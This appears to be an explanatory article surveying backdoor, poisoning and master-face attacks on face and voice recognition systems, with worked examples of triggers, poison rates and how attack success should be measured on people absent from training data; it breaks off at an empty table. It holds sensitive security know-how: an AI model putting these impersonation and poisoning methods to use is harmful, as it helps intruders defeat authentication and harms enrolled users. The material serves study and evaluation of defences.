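# Backdoor triggers in face and voice recognition that work on people absent from the training data

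## How biometric systems recognise new people, and how training data can be poisoned

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model, often by altering part of its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, which may be a printed pattern, a pair of glasses, a tone, or a particular face or voice. Biometric systems recognise people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits, and an attacker who plants a backdoor in one usually wants to enable impersonation, in which the system mistakes a person who presents the trigger for someone else.

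The first backdoors in neural networks, published in 2017, targeted classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list. Most face and voice recognition does not use a fixed list. The people who open a door with their face or confirm a bank transfer by voice were usually absent from the training data, so an attacker has no samples of them to poison. How much that protects them depends on how the system compares one recording with another.

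### Training, enrolment and verification

*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of backdoors in voice authentication, divides such systems into three stages. In training, the developer feeds a neural network recordings of many speakers until it can tell them apart. In enrolment, a new user speaks a few sentences, which the network turns into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system stores it. In verification, someone claiming to be that user speaks, and the system compares the new embedding with the stored one. Face recognition systems go through the same stages with images.

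If the training speakers are numbered 1 to T, the enrolled users start at T + 1. The two groups are separate because enrolling a user adds a record to a database without changing the network, so a developer can train one model and install it for any customer without knowing who will use it. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), who tested backdoors in complete face recognition systems, describe modern face recognition this way in *SoK*. They criticise most earlier backdoor research for assuming a closed set, in which the system is only used on people from its training data. Recognising people from outside that data is called open-set recognition.

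The comparison usually comes down to one number. For a stored embedding *a* and a new embedding *b*, the system accepts the claim if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold δ:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\;\ge\;\delta$$

In a simplified system whose embeddings have only two numbers, a user enrols and the system stores (3, 4). When the same user returns, the new recording gives (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. This is above the threshold δ = 0.7, so the system accepts the user. A stranger who claims the same name produces (5, 0), which has a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6, and the system refuses. The similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, which is about 16 degrees for the user and 53 for the stranger; the threshold corresponds to about 46 degrees. Real embeddings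 are longer, often 512 numbers, but are compared in the same way.

### Learned comparisons and fixed comparisons

Some systems replace the fixed cosine formula with a comparison that the network learns. In a Siamese network, two copies of one network, with identical weights, each process one of the two samples, and further layers turn both results into a score for "same person". The network is trained on pairs of samples labelled "same" or "different". Guo, Tondi and Barni attacked a system of this type in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), and *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) covers the equivalent attack on speaker verification.

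The other design trains an extractor, a network that outputs only an embedding, and compares embeddings with the cosine formula. The developer trains the extractor as a classifier. A temporary last layer holds one vector for each person in the training data, and the network learns to place each image's embedding close to the right person's vector. After training, the developer removes that layer and keeps the rest.

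Ordinary classifier training does this job poorly. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, point out that it yields embeddings good enough to separate the people in the training set but too loosely arranged to tell new people apart. A large-margin loss repairs this by making the training task harder than it needs to be. Deng and colleagues put the three best-known versions (SphereFace, CosFace and their own ArcFace) into one formula. For a single image of person *y* it amounts to:

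$$\ell=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\bigl(s\,[\cos\theta_j-(\cos(m_1\theta_y+m_2)-m_3)]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

θ<sub>y</sub> is the angle between the image's embedding and the vector of the person shown, θ<sub>j</sub> is the angle between the embedding and the vector of another person *j*, and *s* is a scale factor that Deng and colleagues set to 64. Training lowers this loss, averaged over the images. The three *m* terms are the margins. SphereFace multiplies the angle θ<sub>y</sub> by *m*<sub>1</sub>, ArcFace adds *m*<sub>2</sub> to it, and CosFace subtracts *m*<sub>3</sub> from its cosine. The formula becomes the ordinary loss on normalised vectors when *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and the other two margins are zero.

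ArcFace's usual margin is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Suppose an image lies 30 degrees from the vector of the right person. Without a margin, the image counts as correctly placed once every other person's vector is more than 30 degrees away. With the margin, ArcFace calculates the loss as if the image were 59 degrees from the right vector, so the other vectors must be more than 59 degrees away. Training can meet this condition only by moving each person's images closer together and leaving gaps between people. In a toy experiment with eight people and two-number embeddings, Deng and colleagues found blurred borders between neighbours under the ordinary loss and clear gaps under ArcFace.

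The sum in the formula runs only over people in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that strangers will also land in compact, well-separated clusters, but there is good experimental evidence that they do. After removing everyone who appeared in both training and test data, Deng and colleagues measured 99.53% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs of 5,749 people, and about 95% on harder sets that compare frontal with profile views or photographs taken decades apart. The method can also be used for voices. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) applies the ArcFace loss to speaker verification.

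An attacker has to poison the two designs differently. A Siamese network has trainable weights in the comparison itself, so poisoned pairs can train it to output "same" when a trigger appears. With an extractor, the comparison is a cosine, which has no weights to train, so the attacker has to change where the network places embeddings, with no guarantee that the new positions will help the attack.

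### Error rates

Raising the similarity threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users. Suppose ten genuine users produce similarities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.52 with their own stored embeddings, while ten impostors, each claiming somebody else's name, produce 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected |
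|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The middle column gives the false acceptance rate and the right-hand column the false rejection rate. Both are 10% at a threshold of 0.65, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. It is useful for comparing models, but an operator guarding something valuable will pick a much stricter threshold. In tests by Le Roux and colleagues, one clean face extractor rejected 7.3% of genuine comparisons on a demanding benchmark when the threshold allowed one false acceptance in a thousand, and 15.3% when it allowed one in ten thousand.

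Suppose the same ten impostors try again with a trigger, and eight of them score above the 0.65 threshold. The attack success rate is 80%, but the system would have accepted one of the ten without the trigger, so this rate means little without the false acceptance rate. An attack that often succeeds at a low threshold may also succeed less often at a higher one.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack, so a 95% success rate can describe quite different results in two studies. For a classifier, an attack succeeds when an image with the trigger receives the label the attacker chose. For backdoored extractors, Le Roux and colleagues mostly count pairs of different people whom the system matches when both carry the trigger.

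### Poisoning a classifier

In a basic poisoning attack, the attacker adds a pattern to some training images and changes their labels to a target label. The developer then trains the network as usual. Because the altered images share only the pattern and the label, the network learns to associate the two, but it still works normally on images without the pattern.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers added a bright pixel, or a small group of them, to the bottom right corner of some images and relabelled those images as another digit. They repeated the single-pixel attack for all 90 combinations of true and false digit. The backdoored networks gave the false digit on at least 99.91% of marked images. Their error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, far too little for a routine accuracy check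 to reveal. In a second experiment, on American traffic signs, adding a yellow square the size of a sticky note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real note on it.

In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) described an attack on face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and a network that named the person in each frame. They pasted a pair of glasses onto a few faces and labelled those images as one chosen person. Fifty-seven such images, about one in ten thousand, were enough to make the network give that person's name to roughly 90% of faces with the glasses. Accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.5 to 98%, compared with 97.8% for a network trained without the poisoned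 images.

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses, with five friends posing in sunglasses and in reading glasses from five angles each. In each test, they left one friend out of the training data and poisoned the data with photographs of the other four, plus digitally edited images. With sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five friends after 40 poisoned samples. For the other three it stayed below 100% even after 200, and reading glasses worked less well. The backdoor therefore worked on people who were new to the network, but only in a limited sense, because the name the network gave still belonged to one of the 1,283 people.

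Both studies used poison-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered samples. Anyone who looks at such an image can see that its label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target person and leaves the labels correct. The network may then learn to identify that person partly by the trigger, though training encourages this less because the face alone already predicts the label.

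Poison rates for poison-label and clean-label attacks are hard to compare. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines one ratio over the whole training set and another within a single class. If an attacker alters 30 of one person's 100 images in a set of a million, the first ratio is 0.003% and the second is 30%. Le Roux and colleagues give 5% for their poison-label attacks on face extractors and 30% for their clean-label ones. The training set contains tens of thousands of people and there is a single target, so the 30% is presumably a share of the target's images.

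### A person without a label

This kind of poisoning needs a target label, and a person who enrols after training has none. It adds terms to the training loss that penalise every answer except the target label *t* for an image with the trigger, and *t* has to be one of the classes in the training data. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) concludes that an attacker therefore cannot tie a trigger to an enrolled speaker in the way one ties it to a class.

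An attacker can still poison an extractor's training data, using a person in that data as the target. The network learns to place images with the trigger near that person's vector. The developer then discards the last layer, and the label with it, but the extractor still tends to place images with the trigger close together.

Let that spot be the direction (1, 0) in the two-number example. The user whose stored embedding is (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 with it, so at a threshold of 0.7 the attacker fails. Another user, enrolled at (12, 5), has a similarity of 12/13, or 0.92, so the attacker gets in. The attack therefore depends on whether a user has enrolled near that spot. Such neighbours are common in two dimensions, but in 512 dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. Embeddings of faces and voices are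 not random directions, so close neighbours do occur, but an attacker who wants a particular account cannot count on its embedding being close enough.

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) distinguishes between the target and the victim. The target is the training speaker whose identity serves as the poisoned label, and the victim is the enrolled speaker whom the attacker wants to impersonate. In a closed-set classifier, they are the same person.

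An early experiment suggests that a network can still detect a backdoor trigger after its labels change. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into different classes. The units that had responded to the trigger still did. The trigger reduced accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points in a network trained without the backdoor. However, the mistakes no longer led to an answer of the attacker's choosing.

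By contrast, Chen and colleagues ran one test on a face network whose earlier layers had been trained on clean data, and retrained only the last layer on poisoned images. The glasses still worked, with a 93% success rate, though the attack now took 230 poisoned images. The association between the glasses and the target could only be in the last layer. An open-set system discards that layer, which would remove this particular backdoor.

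### Supplying the data or supplying the model

How far an attacker can improve on the recipe depends on what the attacker controls, and the literature works with two main threat models.

In one threat model, the attacker only supplies data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set but can add a few dozen images, perhaps as a member of the team that collects them. The developer chooses the loss, runs the training and can inspect the data beforehand. To compute a good trigger, the attacker has to use a surrogate model in place of the real one and rely on the two behaving alike.

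In the other scenario, the attacker trains the model or supplies it ready-made. Gu and colleagues considered both a customer who outsources training and one who downloads a pretrained network and adapts it. This attacker can do everything the data supplier can, and can also change the loss function, for example by adding a term that directly rewards the network for placing triggered samples close to other people's embeddings. The customer may check the network's accuracy on clean data, but a well-made backdoor does not reduce that accuracy.

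An attack that works under the second threat model may not work under the first. For example, an attack that needs its own loss function is no danger to a developer who trains in-house on downloaded images. *MASTERKEY* considers both threat models, with an attacker who publishes either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model and waits for a voice service to use it.

How often real developers take such a risk is much less clear than how the attacks work. Le Roux and colleagues state as a premise, without measuring it, that face recognition systems commonly rely on outsourced data and model training. Guo and colleagues argue that voice services need outside recordings to cover customers of different ages and accents, which is plausible, but they do not measure it either.

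Research practice is easier to observe. Deng and colleagues released their cleaned training set, 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, together with pretrained models, and Le Roux and colleagues trained their own face extractors on a set of the same name seven years later. A shared dataset can therefore stay in use among researchers for years, but this is not evidence of what a bank or a border agency has installed, and commercial vendors may well hold large private collections.

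## What it means for a trigger to work on unseen people

In the sunglasses experiment, the network had been trained on the victim's face but not the attacker's. At a bank, the customer may be the one missing from the training data, while the attacker's face or voice may be in the poisoned data. A paper could fairly describe either attack as working on unseen people, but success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

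It helps to ask the same three questions about every attack. Who is unseen: the attacker, the victim or both? Did the victim enrol normally or while carrying the trigger? Does one trigger work against everyone, or does the attacker need a new one for each victim?

### Four kinds of backdoor

The simplest kind of backdoor involves two people whom the attacker picks in advance. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two actors and a system that accepts two images as a match if their embeddings are less than 0.25 apart. An ordinary photograph of Bruce Lee is 1.32 from one of Rowan Atkinson, so the system rejects the match. When Lee's photograph contains a checkerboard pattern, the distance falls to 0.19 and the system identifies Lee as Atkinson. The altered photograph is also 0.87 from an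 ordinary one of Lee, so the system no longer matches it to him.

This is a one-to-one backdoor, which needs both the right impostor and the trigger, so the checkerboard has no effect on anyone else's face. Le Roux and colleagues class the approach as closed-set because the attacker chooses both the impostor and the victim at training time. The model may still serve thousands of new customers, but this backdoor doesn't endanger them.

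The other three kinds can reach people who enrol later. Write *f*(*x*) for the embedding of a sample *x*, *x* ⊕ *t* for the sample with trigger *t* added, *a* and *b* for two attackers or accomplices, and *v* for a victim. The system accepts the impersonation under these conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{victim-specific trigger:}\quad & \cos\bigl(f(x_a\oplus t_v),\,f(x_v)\bigr)\ge\delta\\
\text{master-key backdoor:}\quad & \cos\bigl(f(x_a\oplus t),\,f(x_v)\bigr)\ge\delta\\
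\text{all-to-one backdoor:}\quad & \cos\bigl(f(x_a\oplus t),\,f(x_b\oplus t)\bigr)\ge\delta
\end{aligned}$$

A victim-specific trigger is written as *t* with a subscript *v*, because the attacker chooses or computes a new trigger for each victim and so has to know something about that person. A master-key backdoor has a single *t* that must work for every *v*. In both cases the victim enrolled normally. An all-to-one backdoor also has a single *t*, but it appears on both sides of the comparison, so an insider working with the attacker must have enrolled while carrying it. No attack works on everyone, and the attack success rate is the share of people or pairs for whom the condition holds.

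In the two-number embeddings from earlier, suppose three users have enrolled at (3, 4), (12, 5) and (−3, 4), and the threshold is 0.7. With victim-specific triggers, the attacker needs a separate trigger to move the embedding towards each of these points. A master key needs one embedding that matches all three users. An embedding at (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96 with the first user and 0.97 with the second, but zero with the third, so it matches only the first two. An all-to-one trigger can move its carriers' embeddings anywhere, for example to (0, −5), far from every normal user. The carriers match each other there, and they also match the insider, whose enrolment is at the same point.

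An all-to-one backdoor lets any number of people in under the insider's name. That access is very useful for entering a building but much less useful at a bank, where the backdoor doesn't open an ordinary customer's account.

| Kind | Attacker unseen? | Victim unseen? | Victim enrols normally? | One trigger for all? | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | No | No | Yes | No, one fixed pair | "one-to-one" |
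| Victim-specific | Possible | Yes | Yes | No | no settled name |
| Master-key | Only if anyone can use the key | Yes | Yes | Yes | "universal", "master face", "one-to-all", "wolf" |
| All-to-one | Yes | Yes, but an insider | No, enrols with the trigger | Yes | "all-to-one", sometimes "universal" |

For master keys, the answers in the first column depend on the type of key. If the key is an object or a sound, an attacker who is absent from the training data can use it. If the key is a particular person's face or voice, that person usually appears in the poisoned training data, and only the victims are unseen.

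Papers use the names in the last column inconsistently. Guo, Tondi and Barni use "universal impersonation" in the title of their master-key paper to mean that the victim can be anyone, whereas *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack universal when the attacker can be anyone. "All-to-one" also has two meanings. Unnervik and colleagues use it for an attack in which everyone who carries the trigger is recognised as one victim fixed at training time, much as a poisoned classifier gives every marked image the same label. Le Roux and colleagues use it for the version with an insider, which is the one that works on people who enrol after training.

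The term "wolf" comes from an older practice of classifying the users of biometric systems as animals. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* that sheep match themselves well and other people poorly, goats are hard to match at all, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) applied the word to computer-generated faces that match many people. These faces fool a clean network, meaning one without a backdoor.

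### Master faces on clean models

A master face is an image that a face recognition system accepts as many different people, even though nobody has tampered with the system's training data. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) searched for such faces with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Their algorithm tries many lists, counts how many people in a photo collection each resulting face matches, and uses the best lists to choose the next ones. A small second network predicts which lists are worth trying. After finding one master face, the researchers remove everyone it matches and repeat the search on the rest.

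The test used one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. With FaceNet, an older face extractor, nine images matched 43.82% of these people. At the threshold used, about one in a thousand comparisons between different people gives a false match, so nine random faces should match no more than about 0.9%. Results for two other extractors were 44.15% and 63.92%.

Shmelkin and colleagues searched for their set of nine images using the same 5,749 people on whom they then scored it. Their single-image experiment is better evidence because they searched on 4,038 people and scored the result on the other 1,711. The FaceNet master face matched 17.36% of the first group and 16.60% of the second, so it worked almost as well on people who were not used in the search.

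A single face can match a sixth of a crowd. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this happens because master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where the network has placed many people close together. In one of the extractors that Shmelkin and colleagues tested, nine well-chosen points in the embedding space lay within matching distance of 91.63% of the people, which fits this explanation. Turning those points into pictures was harder. A face detector recognised only two of the nine resulting images as faces, and the best of them matched about 2% of the people.

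Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, avoided that difficulty. They also start by searching for good points in the embedding space, but then slightly change the pixels of an existing photograph until its embedding moves close to one of those points. Nine versions of a photograph of Albert Einstein, which look the same to a casual observer, together matched 58.5% of the 5,749 people. A different photograph of him gave 57.27%. The method needs full access to the model. When the search used one group of 2,500 people, ten images matched 60.22% of that group and 56.9% of 2,500 other people.

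These attacks work on unseen people but do much worse on unseen models. Terhörst and colleagues tested published master faces from two research groups on six newer extractors, including ArcFace. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, and their similarity scores looked like those of ordinary strangers. The faces failed even on Labeled Faces in the Wild, although the searches that produced them had used much of that dataset, so the searches had mainly fitted the model.

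Large-margin training should make master faces harder to find, since it spreads different people's embeddings apart. Terhörst and colleagues calculated the largest share of people that a master face could match if a network separated everyone perfectly, which no real network does. At one threshold, the share was 12.5% with two-number embeddings and 7.5% with three-number embeddings, and they expect it to become negligible at the embedding lengths used in practice.

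The newest result is smaller and more worrying. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, fitted master faces to the target model without having a copy of it. Many organisations rent face comparison from a commercial service, and an attacker can buy similarity scores from the same service. Paik and Hwang used such scores to work out how the model's embeddings lie relative to each other, then chose a handful of faces to match as many people as possible. With five attempts, at a threshold that lets through one stranger in ten thousand, the faces matched 0.441% of people on a modern open-source extractor, compared with 0.054% for random faces. On a commercial service the figures were 0.143% and 0.049%. Paik and Hwang tested only digital images and did not attack any system in use.

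A master-key backdoor aims at the same outcome, but the attacker creates a weakness by poisoning the target model instead of searching for an existing one.

### Attacks at enrolment and afterwards

Other attacks tamper with the stored records without changing the model. FIBA, proposed by Chen, Shen and colleagues, resembles an all-to-one backdoor when used. An insider enrols while wearing a computed patch, and anyone who later wears the same patch passes as the insider. In their example, a student enrols in disguise at a university and then sells the patch to people who want to get in.

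The patch works because face extractors rely on a small part of the face to tell people apart. It covers that part with strong features of its own, so the network extracts similar features from any two wearers. The attacker computes the patch on other models and aims to make it work on an unknown one, without needing pictures of the people who will wear it. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested FIBA on six face models, five commercial services and three devices, and report a highest success rate of 100%. Le Roux and colleagues, who retested the attack in complete systems, list FIBA as an adversarial example, an input designed to mislead a normal model, because it doesn't change the training data.

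UniID, which Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, also plants a disguised face at enrolment, and that one record then admits several attackers. Unlike FIBA, it needs photographs of those attackers to compute the disguise, which is in effect a compromise meant to be close enough to each of their faces. Chen, Shen and colleagues, whose own attack competes with UniID, report that UniID's success falls almost to zero when the number of attackers reaches ten. Because the disguise is computed from the attackers' photographs, UniID gives no evidence about attackers who turn up later, even though the model may never have been trained on any of the people it admits.

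Systems that update their own records give attackers a third opening. To keep up with ageing or a new beard, such a system mixes recently accepted samples into the user's stored record, or template. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked this process in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019). The attacker submits samples close enough to the victim for the system to accept, but which pull the template towards the attacker's own face.

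Suppose, in two dimensions, that the victim's template points at 0 degrees and the attacker's face at 60. The threshold is again 0.7, or about 46 degrees, so the system refuses the attacker. But it accepts a crafted sample at 40 degrees and averages it with the template, which moves the template to 20 degrees. The attacker is now 40 degrees from the template and gets in. The system also still accepts the victim, who is 20 degrees away and therefore doesn't notice the change.

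One injected sample was enough in this example, and sometimes in the experiments, where a single sample led to success rates above 40% against some matching methods. The victim enrolled normally, and after the poisoning the attacker needs no trigger. However, the attacker has to start over with each victim. The attack can also be detected because successive poisoned samples push the template in similar directions. A detector in *Biometric Backdoors* based on this pattern had an equal error rate of about 7% on a single sample and caught more than 99% of attacks after two.

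### When a trigger also works on a clean model

FIBA complicates testing for all-to-one backdoors. If a patch can make two wearers match on a clean model, a high success rate on a poisoned model may have little to do with the poisoning. The usual attack success rate, as Guo and colleagues define it in their overview, covers only the backdoored model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the poisoning from that of the patch alone.

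Suppose a model with a backdoor matches 80% of pairs of people when both wear a certain mask. If a clean model matches 50% of the same masked pairs, the backdoor accounts for 30 percentage points. If the clean model also matches 80%, the backdoor accounts for none. An operator should worry equally in both cases, because attackers get in equally often, but checking the training data would help only in the first. Master keys need the same comparison, because a well-chosen face or voice may match many people even without a backdoor. *MASTERKEY* reports a clean-model baseline for its trigger voice.

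The clean model should be trained in the same way as the poisoned one, as far as possible, but without the poisoned data. Each model also needs its own threshold, set so that both have the same false acceptance rate without the trigger. Poisoning could raise similarity scores in general, and a threshold copied from the clean model would then accept more strangers, with or without the trigger.

Comparing the trigger with no trigger at all is not enough, because masked people may match more often than unmasked ones in any face recognition system.

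### When a class has received one poisoned sample

Some attacks poison a few classes heavily and also succeed on classes with very few poisoned samples. The targets in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, a study of image classifiers, include classes with a single poisoned sample. It is unclear whether a person with only one poisoned sample in the training data should count as unseen.

An unseen identity has no samples in the training data, clean or poisoned. A person with even one poisoned sample is therefore not unseen, even if the image under their label shows somebody else's face. Because the label was used in training, training could pull the marked image towards that person's vector. Someone who enrols a year later has no such vector.

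Success with a single sample still suggests that what a network learns from poison in one class can help an attack on another. This may make success on unseen people more plausible, but only a test on unseen people can show whether the attack works on them.

### What a fair test needs

The people in the test have to be absent from the training data, which is easy to get wrong when famous faces appear in several collections. The people used to design the trigger have to stay out of the test as well. Nazari and colleagues found that their attack's success rate fell by only about three percentage points on people not used in the search for the trigger. UniID needs the attackers' photographs, which suggests that the loss can also be close to total. It is hard to predict how large the loss will be for a new attack. For an all-to-one backdoor, both the insiders and the attackers in the test should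 be new.

The result also needs to be reported with its threshold. When Paik and Hwang allowed five attempts against the open-source extractor, their faces matched 2.743% of people at a false match rate of one in a thousand, but only 0.076% at one in a hundred thousand. The rate for random faces fell from 0.522% to 0.008%. The stricter threshold therefore made the attack much weaker in absolute terms but raised its advantage over random faces from about five times to more than nine, so reporting only one of these comparisons could mislead readers.

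The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. For small rates, an attacker with *k* random faces succeeds with a probability of roughly *k* times the false match rate, which a master face has to beat. If one attempt with a backdoor succeeds against 20% of victims, five independent attempts would succeed against 67%. Repeated attempts with one fixed trigger help less, because a second photograph of the same attacker with the same trigger gives nearly the same embedding and will mostly fail against the same people.

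Systems that search a whole database multiply the opportunities in another way. At a door that opens for any employee, the attacker doesn't have to claim a name, and one match among all the enrolled people is enough. Paik and Hwang give the probability for *N* people, if a set of attempts matches a share ρ of the population:

$$P=1-(1-\rho)^N$$

Their five faces matched 0.441% of people at the threshold of one in ten thousand. If 500 people have enrolled, the formula gives an 89% chance that at least one of them matches, compared with 24% for five random faces. An attack that seems negligible against a single account may therefore be a serious threat to a building where many people are enrolled, so a success rate means little without the number of people the system compares each face with.

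## Triggers fitted to the victim

An attacker who poisons training data can study the people in it, but knows little about the customers who will enrol later. The attacker can assume that a newcomer will resemble somebody in the data. If a trigger moves the attacker's embedding close to a training speaker's, it also moves it fairly close to that of anyone who sounds like that speaker. In a more ambitious version, the attacker describes the victim by features that the network has already learned from other people and encodes that description in the trigger, so the victim doesn't have to resemble anyone in the data.

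Larger training sets contain closer matches to people outside them. In a small preliminary test, Guo and colleagues took speakers from outside a public collection and found the most similar speaker inside it for each. The average similarity was about 0.5 when the collection had 100 speakers and above 0.7 when it had 900.

Even a good lookalike gets the attacker only part of the way. Let cos α be the similarity between the attacker's sample with the trigger and the training speaker, and cos φ the similarity between that speaker and the victim. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the two deviations will usually point in unrelated directions. In that case the attacker's similarity with the victim is roughly the product:

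$$\cos(\text{attacker},\text{victim})\approx\cos\alpha\cdot\cos\varphi$$

If the trigger raises the attacker's similarity to the training speaker to 0.9, and the victim's similarity to that speaker is 0.8, the attacker's estimated similarity to the victim is the product, 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.7. If the victim's similarity is only 0.7, the product falls to 0.63 and the system rejects the attacker. This is only a rule of thumb because real embeddings are not random, but it explains why success drops quickly as the victim's resemblance to the training speaker weakens. It also implies that the trigger will rarely bring the attacker closer to the victim than the training speaker already is.

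### One trigger for each group of voices

In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the training data but does not control training or know who will enrol. They expected that if the attacker added one trigger to the recordings of every training speaker, the network would either fail to associate it with all of them or lose its ability to separate speakers. Training rewards the network for keeping speakers apart, and a single sound cannot be close to hundreds of voices that lie far from each other.

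In three of their four experiments, the single trigger succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases. In the fourth it reached 99.5%, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, a loss of accuracy that a developer would notice. Guo and colleagues later added one tone as the trigger to every speaker's recordings and plotted where the poisoned network placed it. The tone was beside speaker number 9 and far from most of the others.

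Zhai and colleagues therefore compromised between one trigger for everyone and one trigger per person. The attacker runs the training recordings through a pretrained extractor and averages each speaker's embeddings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the speakers into 20 clusters, placing each speaker in the cluster with the nearest centre. Each cluster gets its own trigger, a single-frequency tone 45 decibels below the loudest speech. The attacker adds this tone to the training data of the cluster's speakers at a poison rate of 15%.

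During training, the network learns to associate the tone with those speakers and places it among them. Guo and colleagues saw this when they tested the method with 40 tones between 0 and 20 kHz. A clean network put all 40 in one place despite their widely different frequencies, because none resembles a voice. The poisoned network placed each tone with the speakers whose recordings had contained it.

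During the attack, the attacker claims to be the victim and plays the tones one after another, without having to speak. The attacker doesn't know which group the victim's voice belongs to, but expects it to be near one of them.

The experiments used d-vector and x-vector, two older designs for speaker embeddings. One dataset was TIMIT, in which 630 people each read ten sentences in good recording conditions. The other was a sample of 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, a collection of noisy speech from YouTube videos. Zhai and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, or about 63 people from TIMIT and 50 from VoxCeleb. They enrolled each of these people five times and counted an attack as successful if the system accepted any of the 20 tones.

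| Model and dataset | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, poisoned | Success of 20 tones, clean | Success of 20 tones, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 5.3% | 2.5% | 63.5% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 45.0% |

The same tones hardly ever worked on clean models, so the poisoning caused nearly all the success. Zhai and colleagues describe the poisoned models' error rates as on a par with those of clean models. That is fair for three of the rows, but in the last row the poisoned model makes over a third more errors than the clean one.

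Success rose with the number of groups. Smaller groups contain more similar voices, so their tones should fit better. But each additional group also gives the attacker one more attempt, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Louder tones and a higher poison rate also raised success, though the higher poison rate made the model less accurate.

Guo and colleagues compared the attack, which they call ClusterBK, with their own attack, MASTERKEY, which needs only one trigger. They say they reproduced ClusterBK on the d-vector model with 20 tones, and they report success rates of 63.5% on TIMIT and 52.0% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. These rates, and the accompanying error rates of 5.3% and 13.0%, are identical to those in the original paper, although its second dataset was VoxCeleb. A rerun on different recordings would be unlikely to produce identical numbers,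 so the figures may come from the original paper and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### What a limit of three attempts leaves

All these success rates apply only if nobody stops the attacker before the twentieth tone. Guo and colleagues calculate that playing 40 six-second tones takes 240 seconds, which they consider impractical. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* similarly objects to an attack that needs up to 25 separate attempts.

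If a system locks an account after three failures, how much of the 63.5% success rate remains depends on how many tones work on each victim, which Zhai and colleagues do not report. If exactly one of the 20 tones works on each vulnerable person, an attacker who picks three at random has a 3/20 chance of including it, so the success rate is 0.635 × 3/20, or about 9.5%. This is the lowest average rate for random picks, because the attacker is more likely to include a working tone when several work on the same victim.

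Alternatively, each tone might work on any victim with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. In that case:

$$1-(1-p)^{20}=0.635\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx0.049,\qquad 1-(1-p)^3\approx0.14$$

The attacker would get in about 14% of the time. Real triggers probably overlap in a less regular way, so neither figure is a prediction.

The attack looks weaker still when compared with ordinary strangers trying to pass as the victim. On TIMIT, the poisoned d-vector model had an equal error rate of 5.3%, so at that threshold roughly one stranger in 19 would be accepted. If three different strangers tried, the probability that at least one would get in is 1 − 0.947³, or 15%, assuming their chances were independent. With 20 strangers it would be 66%, slightly more than the 20 tones achieved. The table repeats the calculation for all four experiments.

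| Model and dataset | 20 tones, reported | 3 tones, one works per victim | 3 tones, independent | 3 strangers | 20 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
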